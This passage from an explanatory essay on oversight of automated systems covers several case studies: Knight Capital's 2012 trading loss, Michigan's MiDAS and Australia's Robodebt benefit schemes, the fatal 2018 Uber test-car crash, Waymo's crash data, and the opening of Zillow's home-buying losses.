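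Staff had reasons to hesitate. Knight was a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell so that others can trade. Fortune's *Why Knight won't be the only one* (2012) reports that market makers have to stay in the market unless there is a major error. The router carried about 1% or more of all trading in US-listed shares, and an employee who disconnected it over a harmless surge would have had to justify the decision. A rule agreed in advance takes some of that burden off the employee. It might require staff to disconnect the router whenever a position passes a set size and nobody can explain it within two minutes.

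### Why the regulator also wanted automatic limits

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the rule that Knight later broke, gives the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders per second, each for 300 shares at $20. Even a two-minute delay in detecting the problem would let the algorithm send $720 million of orders. The SEC concluded that controls on financial risk "must be automated and applied on a pre-trade basis", meaning that software has to block a bad order before it reaches the market.

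Knight's case was the first under this rule, and the firm paid a $12 million penalty, the SEC (2013) announced. The regulator faulted Knight for missing both kinds of safeguard, those that depend on people and those that depend on software. The main ones would have worked at very different times:

| Missing safeguard | Who or what would have acted | When |
|---|---|---|
| Retesting Power Peg after moving its counter | Engineers | 2005 |
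| Checking that every server had the new code | A second technician | Late July 2012 |
| Reviewing the error emails | An employee assigned to them | From 8:01 on August 1 |
| Comparing orders leaving the router with those entering it | Software | Almost immediately after 9:30 |
| Blocking orders above a limit for the whole firm | Software | Soon after 9:30, depending on the limit |
| Disconnecting the router under a set rule | An employee | Within minutes of 9:30 |

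Knight already had some of what it needed for the automatic limits. The account that collected the unwanted positions on August 1 had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to anything that could stop orders. At the average rate the positions grew, the account would have passed the limit in about a second. One of Knight's trading groups had software that shut down certain strategies when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. The router capped how far an order's price could differ from the market price, but the cap did not apply to orders that arrived before the opening for the opening auction, including the 212 orders.

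In the blog post *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, Varma disputes part of this, arguing that the missing test in 2005 was the worst failure and the missed server perhaps the least serious. This is persuasive because if Knight had tested and repaired Power Peg, the eighth server might have filled the orders in an outdated way and then stopped. Varma also doubts that the router needed its own controls, comparing this to making every routine in a program check the customer's password again. That comparison is less persuasive because the fault arose inside the router, so only a check on the orders coming out, rather than those going in, would have caught it.

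Not all of the safeguards that depended on people required much judgment. The SEC suggests that a "simple double-check" of the installation could have prevented the event, but software can compare the files on eight servers more reliably than a second technician can. Asking in advance what would happen if the router malfunctioned was harder.

Knight's managers had several opportunities to question the firm's controls. In 2011 the compliance department reviewed them under the new rule, but it mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. That October, a trading desk mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that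 Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the firm's controls complied. The chief executive did not notice the error, and eight senior employees had signed a report with a similar one. Another sign-off like these would probably not have prevented the later trading loss.

*Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) offers a more pessimistic explanation. Based on 189 interviews and fieldwork at a trading firm, it argues that automated markets are so complex and tightly connected that they are prone to large accidents. Knight's loss partly fits this explanation because it resulted from a combination of decisions made years apart, each harmless by itself. But any of several ordinary checks would have prevented or contained the loss.

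Automatic limits can also fail. At an SEC meeting on market technology in October 2012, experts broadly supported "kill switches" that would suspend a firm's trading once it exceeded a limit. But according to The Regulatory Review's *Discussion of Securities Market "Kill Switch" Dominates SEC Roundtable* (2012), Lou Steinberg, chief technology officer of the broker TD Ameritrade, warned that computerized switches "carry more potential harm than manual ones" because they can malfunction like any other software. Flanagan (2012) reported in *Exchanges Bank on 'Kill Switches' to Prevent Future Trading Knightmares* that by December, exchanges in the United States and Europe were starting to put safety systems in place.

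People also have to choose the limits. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the industry body that oversees US brokers, lists firms' common failings. Some set limits at unreasonable levels, and some lack adequate procedures for approving changes during the day or for reversing temporary ones. The guidance describes "hard" blocks, which stop an order outright, and "soft" blocks, which hold it until an employee decides whether to release it. Knight's router, by contrast, kept trading until someone stopped it. For soft blocks, FINRA recommends that the employee record the reason and that a supervisor review it separately.

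## Benefit systems that accused people automatically: Michigan and Australia

Knight's staff knew within minutes that something was wrong, but two government agencies ran faulty automated systems for years, partly because each error looked like an ordinary debt letter. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to make fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded repayment of welfare benefits from July 2015 to November 2019.

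Both are government agencies, but auditors, courts and, in Australia, a royal commission (a public inquiry that can compel evidence) uncovered records that companies seldom have to disclose. The agencies also had more power over people than most companies do. Someone who depends on a benefit cannot switch to another provider, and Michigan could take a disputed debt directly from a tax refund. The two cases are therefore more relevant to banks, insurers and debt collectors than to shops.

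### How a wage mismatch became a fraud finding

Michigan had reasons to automate. Unemployment in the state peaked at 15.3% after the 2008 financial crisis, and by 2010 the state's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). State auditors found that the agency may have missed millions of dollars in overpayments. Its staff had also been making mistakes, often in claimants' favor.

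The fullest account of MiDAS is the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 opinion in a lawsuit by five claimants. The court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It ran on logic trees, which are chains of if-then rules, and the agency had written them. A case could pass through every step without anyone looking at it:

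1. MiDAS compared the wages that employers had reported with what the claimant had reported, and flagged any discrepancy.
2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. People who had chosen electronic messages had 10 days to answer, and people who used paper had 14.
3. If no answer came, MiDAS recorded that the claimant had intentionally misled the agency. Some of the multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even when the claimant had also indicated that the error was unintentional.
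4. MiDAS sent notices demanding the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount.
5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS demanded payment and then had the state and federal tax authorities hand over the claimant's refunds. If that did not cover the debt, the agency took part of the claimant's wages.

Fraud requires intent, and step 3 treated a failure to answer as proof of intent. But many people had innocent reasons for not answering, because the agency often posted questionnaires to the online accounts of people who had stopped claiming benefits and had little reason to log in. Patti Jo Cahoo, for example, stopped collecting benefits in June 2013. Her questionnaire appeared almost a year later, and in May 2015 the agency billed her for $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. She admitted deleting some of the agency's emails, which was careless but is weak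 evidence that she had lied about her job in 2013.

Responding did not always help. Grant Bauserman protested a $19,910 bill on time, but the agency still took his tax refund. Three months later it decided he had been eligible for his benefits all along and returned the money.

Some of the discrepancies were not real. Employers often reported wages by the quarter, while claimants reported them by the week, and the agency's policy was to spread the quarterly figure evenly across the weeks when it had nothing better. The agency told one claimant, Khadija Cole, that she had earned exactly $733.45 in every week from early April to late June 2014, and billed her for $4,706 plus a penalty of $18,824. Missing data caused more errors. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records that point to a fault in importing data, so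 the system often accused people without all the information it needed.

### The staff who followed the same rules

The usual explanation is that Michigan had taken people out of the process. Bridge Michigan reports that the state later acknowledged failing to have anyone double-check the computer's conclusions. The claimants' lawyer blamed "the use of algorithms instead of people" in the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

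But according to the court record, staff also made some fraud findings themselves, using the same logic trees. In the file of Michelle Davison, another claimant, employees' names appear beside every step but one. The agency mailed her questionnaire to an address in Flint, and a later notice sent there came back as undeliverable. She then phoned the agency with a new address. Nobody sent the questionnaire again, and within three weeks the agency found that she had committed fraud. She won her appeal in 2017.

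Before MiDAS, staff seem to have used more discretion. A consulting firm, CSG, advised the agency to reverse a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they thought it too harsh on claimants. That reluctance may have cost the state money, but it probably also protected some people who had made honest mistakes. CSG wanted MiDAS to recommend a decision and an examiner to review it. An examiner who agreed could close the case at once, but one who disagreed would need a manager's approval. As in Beck's experiment, the extra work of disagreeing might have discouraged corrections. The agency went further than CSG had proposed and automated many of the findings completely.

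### Comparing 85% with 44%

In 2017 the agency finished reviewing the fraud findings from those two years that nobody had appealed. The results are in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
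| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Altogether, the agency reversed about 44,000 fraud findings, or 70%, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). The better-known figure of 93% comes from an earlier review of about 22,000 cases handled by computer alone (Associated Press, 2017).

The agency did not assign cases to investigators at random. The cases it referred may have had stronger evidence to begin with, or a claimant who had answered the questionnaire, so the gap between 85% and 44% may overstate what the investigators added. If they caused the whole gap, putting one on every case would have prevented about 16,500 of the computer's bad findings, and fewer if they caused only part of it.

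In most of the reversed cases, people had not intended fraud but had still received benefits they were not entitled to, so a reversal does not mean that the claimant owed nothing. The review covered only accusations, so it cannot measure how much real fraud either process missed, and a system that accused almost nobody would do very well on this measure.

Even with those caveats, the review reversed about 9,900 findings that had gone through an investigator. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report on these cases, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives part of the reason. In 72% of the reversals up to that point, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. The agency now reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly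 figures. An alert, unbiased investigator who followed the agency's policy would have made the same error, so most of these failures can be explained without the automation bias and complacency that the monitoring experiments measured. The investigators needed permission to reject the rule, or at least an instruction to phone the employer.

The agency also had little financial reason to question the results. Penalties and interest from people accused of fraud grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), and the legislature took $10 million from the fund to help balance the budget. Knight had a financial reason to stop an error that cost it $10 million a minute, whereas Michigan's errors brought in money. A company whose software overcharges customers or rejects valid insurance claims also profits from its errors,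 so it may need someone whose job is to look for them.

### What the courts decided

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. In early 2017 it settled a federal lawsuit by agreeing to make its new practices binding, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

Bauserman and others sued for damages. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three that they could seek money from the state for violating their constitutional right to a fair process, because they had no other adequate remedy. Three months later the parties announced a $20 million settlement, which a judge approved in January 2024. About 3,200 people shared it, an average of roughly $6,250 each before lawyers' fees. By then, some had waited nearly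 nine years. Carr describes foreclosures, bankruptcies and failed credit checks that outlasted the original accusations.

The attempt to hold individual officials responsible was less successful. In 2023, a federal appeals court ruled in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw) that two agency supervisors were immune. The four remaining claimants had all received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took any money, and no earlier case had clearly established that such a procedure was unlawful. The court did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices violated the Constitution.

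### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Australia's Department of Human Services made the same arithmetic error as Michigan, on a larger scale. Australian benefits depend on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed earnings over longer periods, often a whole year. The department's Robodebt scheme divided the total evenly among the fortnights, a method called income averaging.

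Suppose someone earns $26,000 between July and December, loses the job, and earns nothing between January and June. Suppose also that the benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200. (All of these figures are invented.)

| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit paid | None claimed | $600 |
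| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due after averaging | None claimed | $200 |

The person reported everything correctly and received the right amount. Averaging makes it look as if they earned $1,000 every fortnight and were overpaid $400 in 13 of them, so the department demands $5,200. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year, but people usually claim unemployment benefits because their income has changed.

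Before the scheme, compliance officers handled about 20,000 mismatch cases a year and could ask employers for pay records. Robodebt passed most of this work to recipients, who had to go online and confirm or correct the tax office's figure. The scheme covered payments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to the abstract of *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, so some people needed payslips more than five years old. They could not force a former employer to produce them. If they did not respond or could not find the records, the system used the average. By Christmas 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, reports LSJ, an Australian law society journal.

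People inside the government had objected. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that calculating debts this way did not fit the law. In 2015, ministers approved a proposal that nevertheless stated that no new legislation was needed. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at the Department of Human Services, saw the errors in individual cases and raised them with managers. She wrote to the head of the department in early 2017, but the scheme continued for more than two years after that.

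Trained people recognized both problems at the time, the officer from her cases and the lawyers from the statute, but this made little difference because managers could ignore their objections. Too few people had the authority to stop Robodebt, or too few of those who had it wanted to use it.

In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. In 2020 it settled a class action and cancelled all debts based wholly or partly on averaging, according to a summary by the financial regulator APRA (2024). Mortgage Business reports that the scheme had raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or about $4,000 each.

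The royal commission reported in July 2023 that the scheme's results were inaccurate and that its method broke the income rules in the Social Security Act. Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes the commission's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission also concluded that officials knew from the start that the scheme was inconsistent with the law, as Schneider notes in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, recorded the scheme's harm to people, including an account of a young man's suicide.

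### Laws that require a human

After MiDAS, Michigan passed a law requiring human verification of fraud findings. In the year to September 2016, when staff were making the findings, judges reversed or changed the agency's decisions in 41% of the appeals they heard. This is not the error rate of the new process, because people tend to appeal the decisions they think are wrong, and some of these appeals probably concerned older or non-fraud cases. But it is higher than one would expect if adding people had solved the problem.

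The European Union has two broader rules. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 25, 2018, restricts decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organization may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorizes it. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. In the third, the law itself must contain safeguards.

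Article 22 would have restricted Michigan's 40,195 computer-only findings, although a government could have authorized them by law. It is less clear whether it would have applied to the other 22,589, because an investigator took part in them. European data protection authorities have advised that token human involvement is not enough to avoid Article 22, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By that reasoning, Article 22 might still have applied to cases where an employee had to follow the logic trees.

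Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. A separate article requires organizations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include deciding who gets public benefits and reclaiming them. Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to December 2, 2027 for these uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so it has no track record yet.

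The EU AI Act would probably not have covered MiDAS or Robodebt, because its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. MiDAS's logic trees and Robodebt's averaging both fit that description. Whether a system counts as AI is therefore a poor first question for a company deciding where it needs human oversight.

### Green's objection and the replies

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that laws requiring human oversight of algorithms can do harm. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that staff keep their discretion, and some require meaningful human involvement. Green first argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, citing research on automation bias and evidence from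 bail hearings and child-welfare screening.

His second point is that if oversight does not work, requiring it makes a bad system look safe, so agencies can adopt tools that they would otherwise have had trouble defending. The requirement also shifts blame. When the system errs, the agency can point to the employee who approved the result, although the managers who bought the system and the vendor who built it had more influence over the outcome.

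Michigan's case fits much of this argument. A rule requiring human review would have left the averaging policy in place, and the agency could have defended each finding by saying that an investigator had approved it. The companies that had worked on MiDAS made a similar defense in the lawsuit, arguing that human examiners had decided most of the claimants' cases. The court replied that the logic trees had determined the results whether or not a human decided the case.

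Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review that evidence. Michigan could have done a basic version of this by checking only 50 of MiDAS's findings against weekly pay records and asking those claimants to explain themselves. If the later reversal rate is any guide, about 42 of the findings would have failed. But a trial helps only if someone acts on the results, and Robodebt itself started as a pilot.

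Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that people do more than catch errors. They list nine roles for humans, including protecting dignity and providing accountability, and would keep a person in some processes even if accuracy did not improve. Their argument is persuasive for fraud decisions. MiDAS was not programmed to decide whether a claimant had meant to mislead the agency, and wage records don't show intent, so someone has to hear the claimant's explanation before calling them a fraud. The argument does not extend to tasks such as calculating the amount of an overpayment, where a person may add only delay.

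Others accept Green's evidence but conclude that the law should specify better oversight. Johann Laux (2024), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes designing oversight on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail, with measures such as limited terms, collective decisions and a duty to give reasons. Gaube and colleagues say that overseers need enough understanding to recognize a problem and enough control to act on it. Michigan's investigators lacked that control, and so did Taylor. These conditions are sensible, but few studies have tested whether organizations that meet them catch more errors, so Green's demand for evidence applies to them too.

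Gaube and colleagues also distinguish oversight of single outputs from "systemic" oversight, in which people review results over weeks or months and can change the system or the rules. Green's evidence is mostly about the first kind. Systemic oversight does not require anyone to spot one bad finding among hundreds, and Michigan had the data for it. The backlog of appeals waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to a state audit covered by FOX 17 (2016), and judges had sided with the agency in only 21% of non-fraud cases. An official who tracked both numbers and had the power to suspend the automatic findings could have acted well before the agency did that August.

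## The Uber test car and its safety driver

A safety driver sits at the wheel of a self-driving test car to take over if it fails. Safety drivers have only seconds to notice a failure, whereas Michigan's officials had months of appeals to alert them. On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Neither the software nor the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, acted in time.

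The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It used the car's sensor data, Vasquez's phone records and video from a camera facing the driver's seat.

### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo SUV with Uber's own sensors and software. The software had been driving for 19 minutes, and the car was traveling at about 44 mph in the right lane when Herzberg started to cross from the left.

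| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down toward the center console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, then predicts that it will stay in the next lane | |
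| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | |
| 1.2 | Detects a bicycle directly in the car's path, recognizes an emergency and starts a one-second delay | |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Ends the delay, sounds an alert and plans to slow gently | |
| 0.02 | | Takes the wheel, at 39 mph |

The software detected Herzberg early, but each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, which showed where she was going, and treated her as a new object. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. The design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

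Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not signal to the operator that the delay had started. If the maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision when the delay ended, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently instead of braking hard to soften the impact. That night the alert came when the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg.

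The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's crossing. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed ideal sensors, but a track test by Thatcham Research in Britain also found that a standard car would have stopped in time or slowed significantly. Uber fixed the radar and braking conflicts before it resumed testing that December.

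The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, but Vasquez had only about one because she was not paying attention.

### How Uber organized the job

Until the fall of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat at the wheel, and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. After installing a tablet that made recording simpler, Uber gave both jobs to the person at the wheel, which let it run more cars. The operator sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet. The experiments with pairs of students give some reason to doubt that a second person would have spotted Herzberg, but a colleague in the next seat would have made it much harder for Vasquez to watch television.

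Vasquez had completed the same 11.2-mile loop 73 times with the software driving. On her first loop that night, she passed the crash site about 23 minutes before the crash, so at that pace 73 loops would take roughly 28 hours. Uber told operators to keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake. It let them drive for up to four and a half hours before a mandatory break, far longer than the half hour or so that people kept effective watch in Mackworth's studies.

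Vasquez could not judge from her own experience how closely she needed to watch. A car that needed its driver to intervene once in every 100 loops would have about an even chance of completing 73 without trouble. Uber had much better information, because its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. It also knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks. It used motorized dummies to train operators to watch for them, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians. Uber had prepared its operators for this hazard but not its software, much as the designers Bainbridge described left operators whatever tasks they had not automated.

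The camera in the car showed that Vasquez spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down toward the bottom of the center console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. A television show was streaming on her account throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its records showed that she had not.

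Supervisors rarely watched these recordings, usually only after someone reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber fired nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings. She had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

Regular video reviews would have been a much easier form of human oversight than Vasquez's own job, because a supervisor can pause the video, rewatch it and take a day to decide what to do. If her earlier trips resembled this one, ten minutes of footage would have shown her looking down for about three minutes.

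### Complacency, causes and the criminal case

The NTSB called Vasquez's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and found that Uber had not adequately recognized this risk or developed effective ways to control it. It reviewed the research on monitoring and concluded that "humans are very poor at this task". In a separate statement, NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg attributed automation complacency to Uber as well, arguing that the company dropped the second person partly because the tests were going so well.

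Complacency explains only part of what Vasquez did. She had placed the phone in the console before leaving the garage, so her attention did not simply drift after a long quiet spell. Still, 73 uneventful loops may have made watching a television show seem like a small risk.

The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, concluded that the probable cause of the crash was that Vasquez, distracted by her phone, failed to monitor the road and the software. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risks inadequately, overseeing its operators ineffectively and lacking measures against complacency. The other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona did not oversee testing sufficiently.

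Arizona's rules were looser for cars with a person inside. From March 1, 2018, companies testing empty cars had to give Arizona a written statement that the cars met federal standards or had an exemption, and that they could reach a reasonably safe state after a failure. Uber did not have to do this because its car had an operator on board. Having a human overseer reduced the scrutiny of a system that needed more of it, which is close to what Green warned about.

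Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and she pleaded not guilty, according to DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Billeaud and Snow reported in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*. The original charge carried at least a year in prison, KTNV reported, and under the plea agreement the endangerment conviction would become a misdemeanor if she completed probation.

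### Whether the safety driver should answer for the crash

Some researchers think it unfair to hold people responsible for failing at a job that almost anyone would do badly. In *To automate or not to automate*, Young and Stanton quote Peter Hancock, who called people "magnificently disqualified" for stepping in when automation can no longer cope. Much of the Tempe case supports this objection. Uber had removed the second person, switched off the Volvo's emergency braking and designed an alert that came too late to help.

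The objection is weaker as a defense of Vasquez herself, because she broke an explicit rule and looking at the road would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe. It would be a much stronger defense of an operator who had faced forward all evening and still missed Herzberg.

But her choice does not excuse the company. Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe alone. A safeguard that depends on hundreds of people obeying a dull rule for hours, with almost nobody checking, will sometimes fail, and Uber already had evidence of this from 18 earlier violations. Prosecuting one operator might make others put their phones away, but it would not help those who are trying to concentrate and can't.

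Uber's later changes addressed both problems. Uber put a second person back in the car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. A new camera system sounded a chime when the operator looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also removed the one-second delay and restricted testing to 25 mph. According to Uber's own simulation, the newer software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

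### The crash record of cars without a driver

Another response to poor monitoring is to remove the safety driver. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has by far the most public data on their performance. *Rise of the machines*, a 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo publishes its own comparison, using methods from peer-reviewed papers by its researchers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a third study, based on insurance claims, that the reinsurer Swiss Re conducted with Waymo.

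| Data | Driverless miles | Comparison group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, 2021 to 2024 | About 50 million | Human drivers in the same areas and years, about 222 billion miles | 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to police |
| Waymo, through June 2026 | 271.3 million | Average human crash rates in the same cities, adjusted for where Waymo drives | 82% fewer crashes with injuries; 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths |
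| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | Human drivers of the latest generation of cars | 86% fewer property-damage claims; 90% fewer injury claims |

Waymo's percentages imply that its cars had about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, while average human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo also counts seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with about 93 expected. The insurance study suggests that newer cars with better safety features explain little of Waymo's advantage.

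The IIHS result is the most independent, but it is based on only 64 crashes. Smart Cities Dive reports rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Because the count is so small, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, the reduction also varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, while in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

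Driverless-car companies must report even minor contact, while people often don't call the police after a small crash. The IIHS researchers therefore had to judge which crashes a person would have reported, and they counted only 22% of 736 crashes (Carrier Management, 2026). A stricter or looser standard would change the result. IIHS had mileage data only for Waymo, so it couldn't calculate crash rates for the other companies, and its findings provide little evidence about their safety.

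Comparing injuries is also difficult because about half the driverless cars that crashed had no passengers who could be hurt (Jang, 2026, *Where ADS Crashes Differ*). Among the crashes Jang compared, 28% of those in driverless cars caused an injury, compared with 66% of those in human-driven cars. The figure was 44% for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Empty cars probably inflate Waymo's advantage in injury crashes, but they cannot explain why its cars injured so few pedestrians.

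Average human driving is also a low standard, because it includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo says there is too little mileage data to calculate a comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers. Its comparison also excludes freeways and covers cities with little snow.

Even with these limits, the evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than the human drivers around them is strong. It does not show whether a safety driver would make them safer, because all three comparisons are with people who were driving rather than supervising. It also does not support removing the safety driver from a car like Uber's in 2018, which would have hit Herzberg even with nobody in the driver's seat.

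### Keeping the whole task or handing it over

Under Young and Stanton's "cliff-edge" rule, people should stay in control until the machine can do everything, which would have ruled out Vasquez's job as a permanent arrangement. Until then, they would use the same sensors to inform drivers, for example by warning them when they are too close to the car ahead. They also accept automatic safety systems that stay in the background until needed. In Tempe, that would have meant a person driving an ordinary Volvo with its emergency braking switched on. Vasquez would have had to watch the road to steer, and the Volvo might have stopped even if she had looked away.

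The rule is less convincing about when to let the machine take over. Young and Stanton want to wait for "perfect reliability", which they thought in 2023 was probably decades away for driving. Waymo's cars had about 180 crashes with injuries in 271.3 million miles, including those that other drivers caused. Average human drivers would have had more than 1,000 over the same distance, so waiting for perfection would have meant hundreds more injury crashes. A better test is whether the machine alone does less harm than the best arrangement that includes a person.

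Few studies of supervision recommend avoiding the supervisor's role, although Young and Stanton also claim widespread support for holding automation back. In *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation*, Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019) sorted the recommendations in influential studies into six groups. Fewer than about 5% of the studies suggested avoiding the role, while around 70% or more suggested supporting the supervisor's thinking or making better use of information from the surroundings. This may be partly because researchers who study how to keep supervisors alert usually assume there will be supervisors.

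The rule also doesn't cover development, because a company has to test a car in traffic before it can know the car is ready to drive alone. Waymo used safety drivers too, and 25 of its 89 police-reportable crashes in the IIHS study happened under supervision. During testing, Uber's later precautions make more sense than a ban on partial automation.

An office can often avoid this risk by testing new software on the same invoices its clerks are processing. The clerks continue to approve payments, and the company compares their decisions with the software's, which can't pay anyone. The clerks stay in practice, and nobody has to catch the software's mistakes before money leaves the account. If the software proves better on some types of invoice, the company can let it handle those entirely and leave the rest to the clerks.

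## Zillow's home-buying business

Managers at Zillow, a US property website, allegedly overruled a pricing model so that the company could buy more homes. That would be the opposite of Rafaela Vasquez's mistake of not overruling her car's software when it was wrong. Zillow closed its home-buying business in November 2021, expecting to lose more than $500 million on homes it had bought or agreed to buy. Its chief executive blamed the difficulty of forecasting prices, while investors blamed the managers.

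### Forecasts that missed in both directions

Zillow is best known for the Zestimate, its software's estimate of a home's value. In 2018 the company started Zillow Offers, which gave owners a quick sale by buying their homes for cash, then renovated and resold the homes. Zillow expected to make money only by buying and selling in large numbers, and it aimed to buy 5,000 homes a month.

To set an offer, Zillow had to predict what the home would sell for three to six months later. This is harder than estimating its current value because the sale price also depends on how the whole market moves. On Zillow Group's earnings call (2021), chief executive Rich Barton said the company had meant to be a market maker, as Knight was in shares, and not to bet on prices. It had aimed to stay within 2% of breaking even on its homes. Instead, it made 5.76% in the second quarter of 2021 and expected to lose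 5% to 7% in the fourth.

In the third quarter Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). On October 18 it confirmed that it had paused new purchases, citing a backlog of renovations, and on November 2 it announced it would close the business. In its quarterly results, Zillow Group (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get. It forecast another $240 million to $265 million of losses, up to $569 million in all, and planned to cut about a quarter of its staff. Barton told investors that Zillow had been "unable to predict future pricing of homes to a level of accuracy" that would make the business safe, according to Inman's *Zillow to shut down iBuying program Zillow Offers* (2021).

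In the usual account of the failure, an algorithm priced the homes, the housing market weakened, and Zillow ended up with thousands of homes worth less than it had paid for them.

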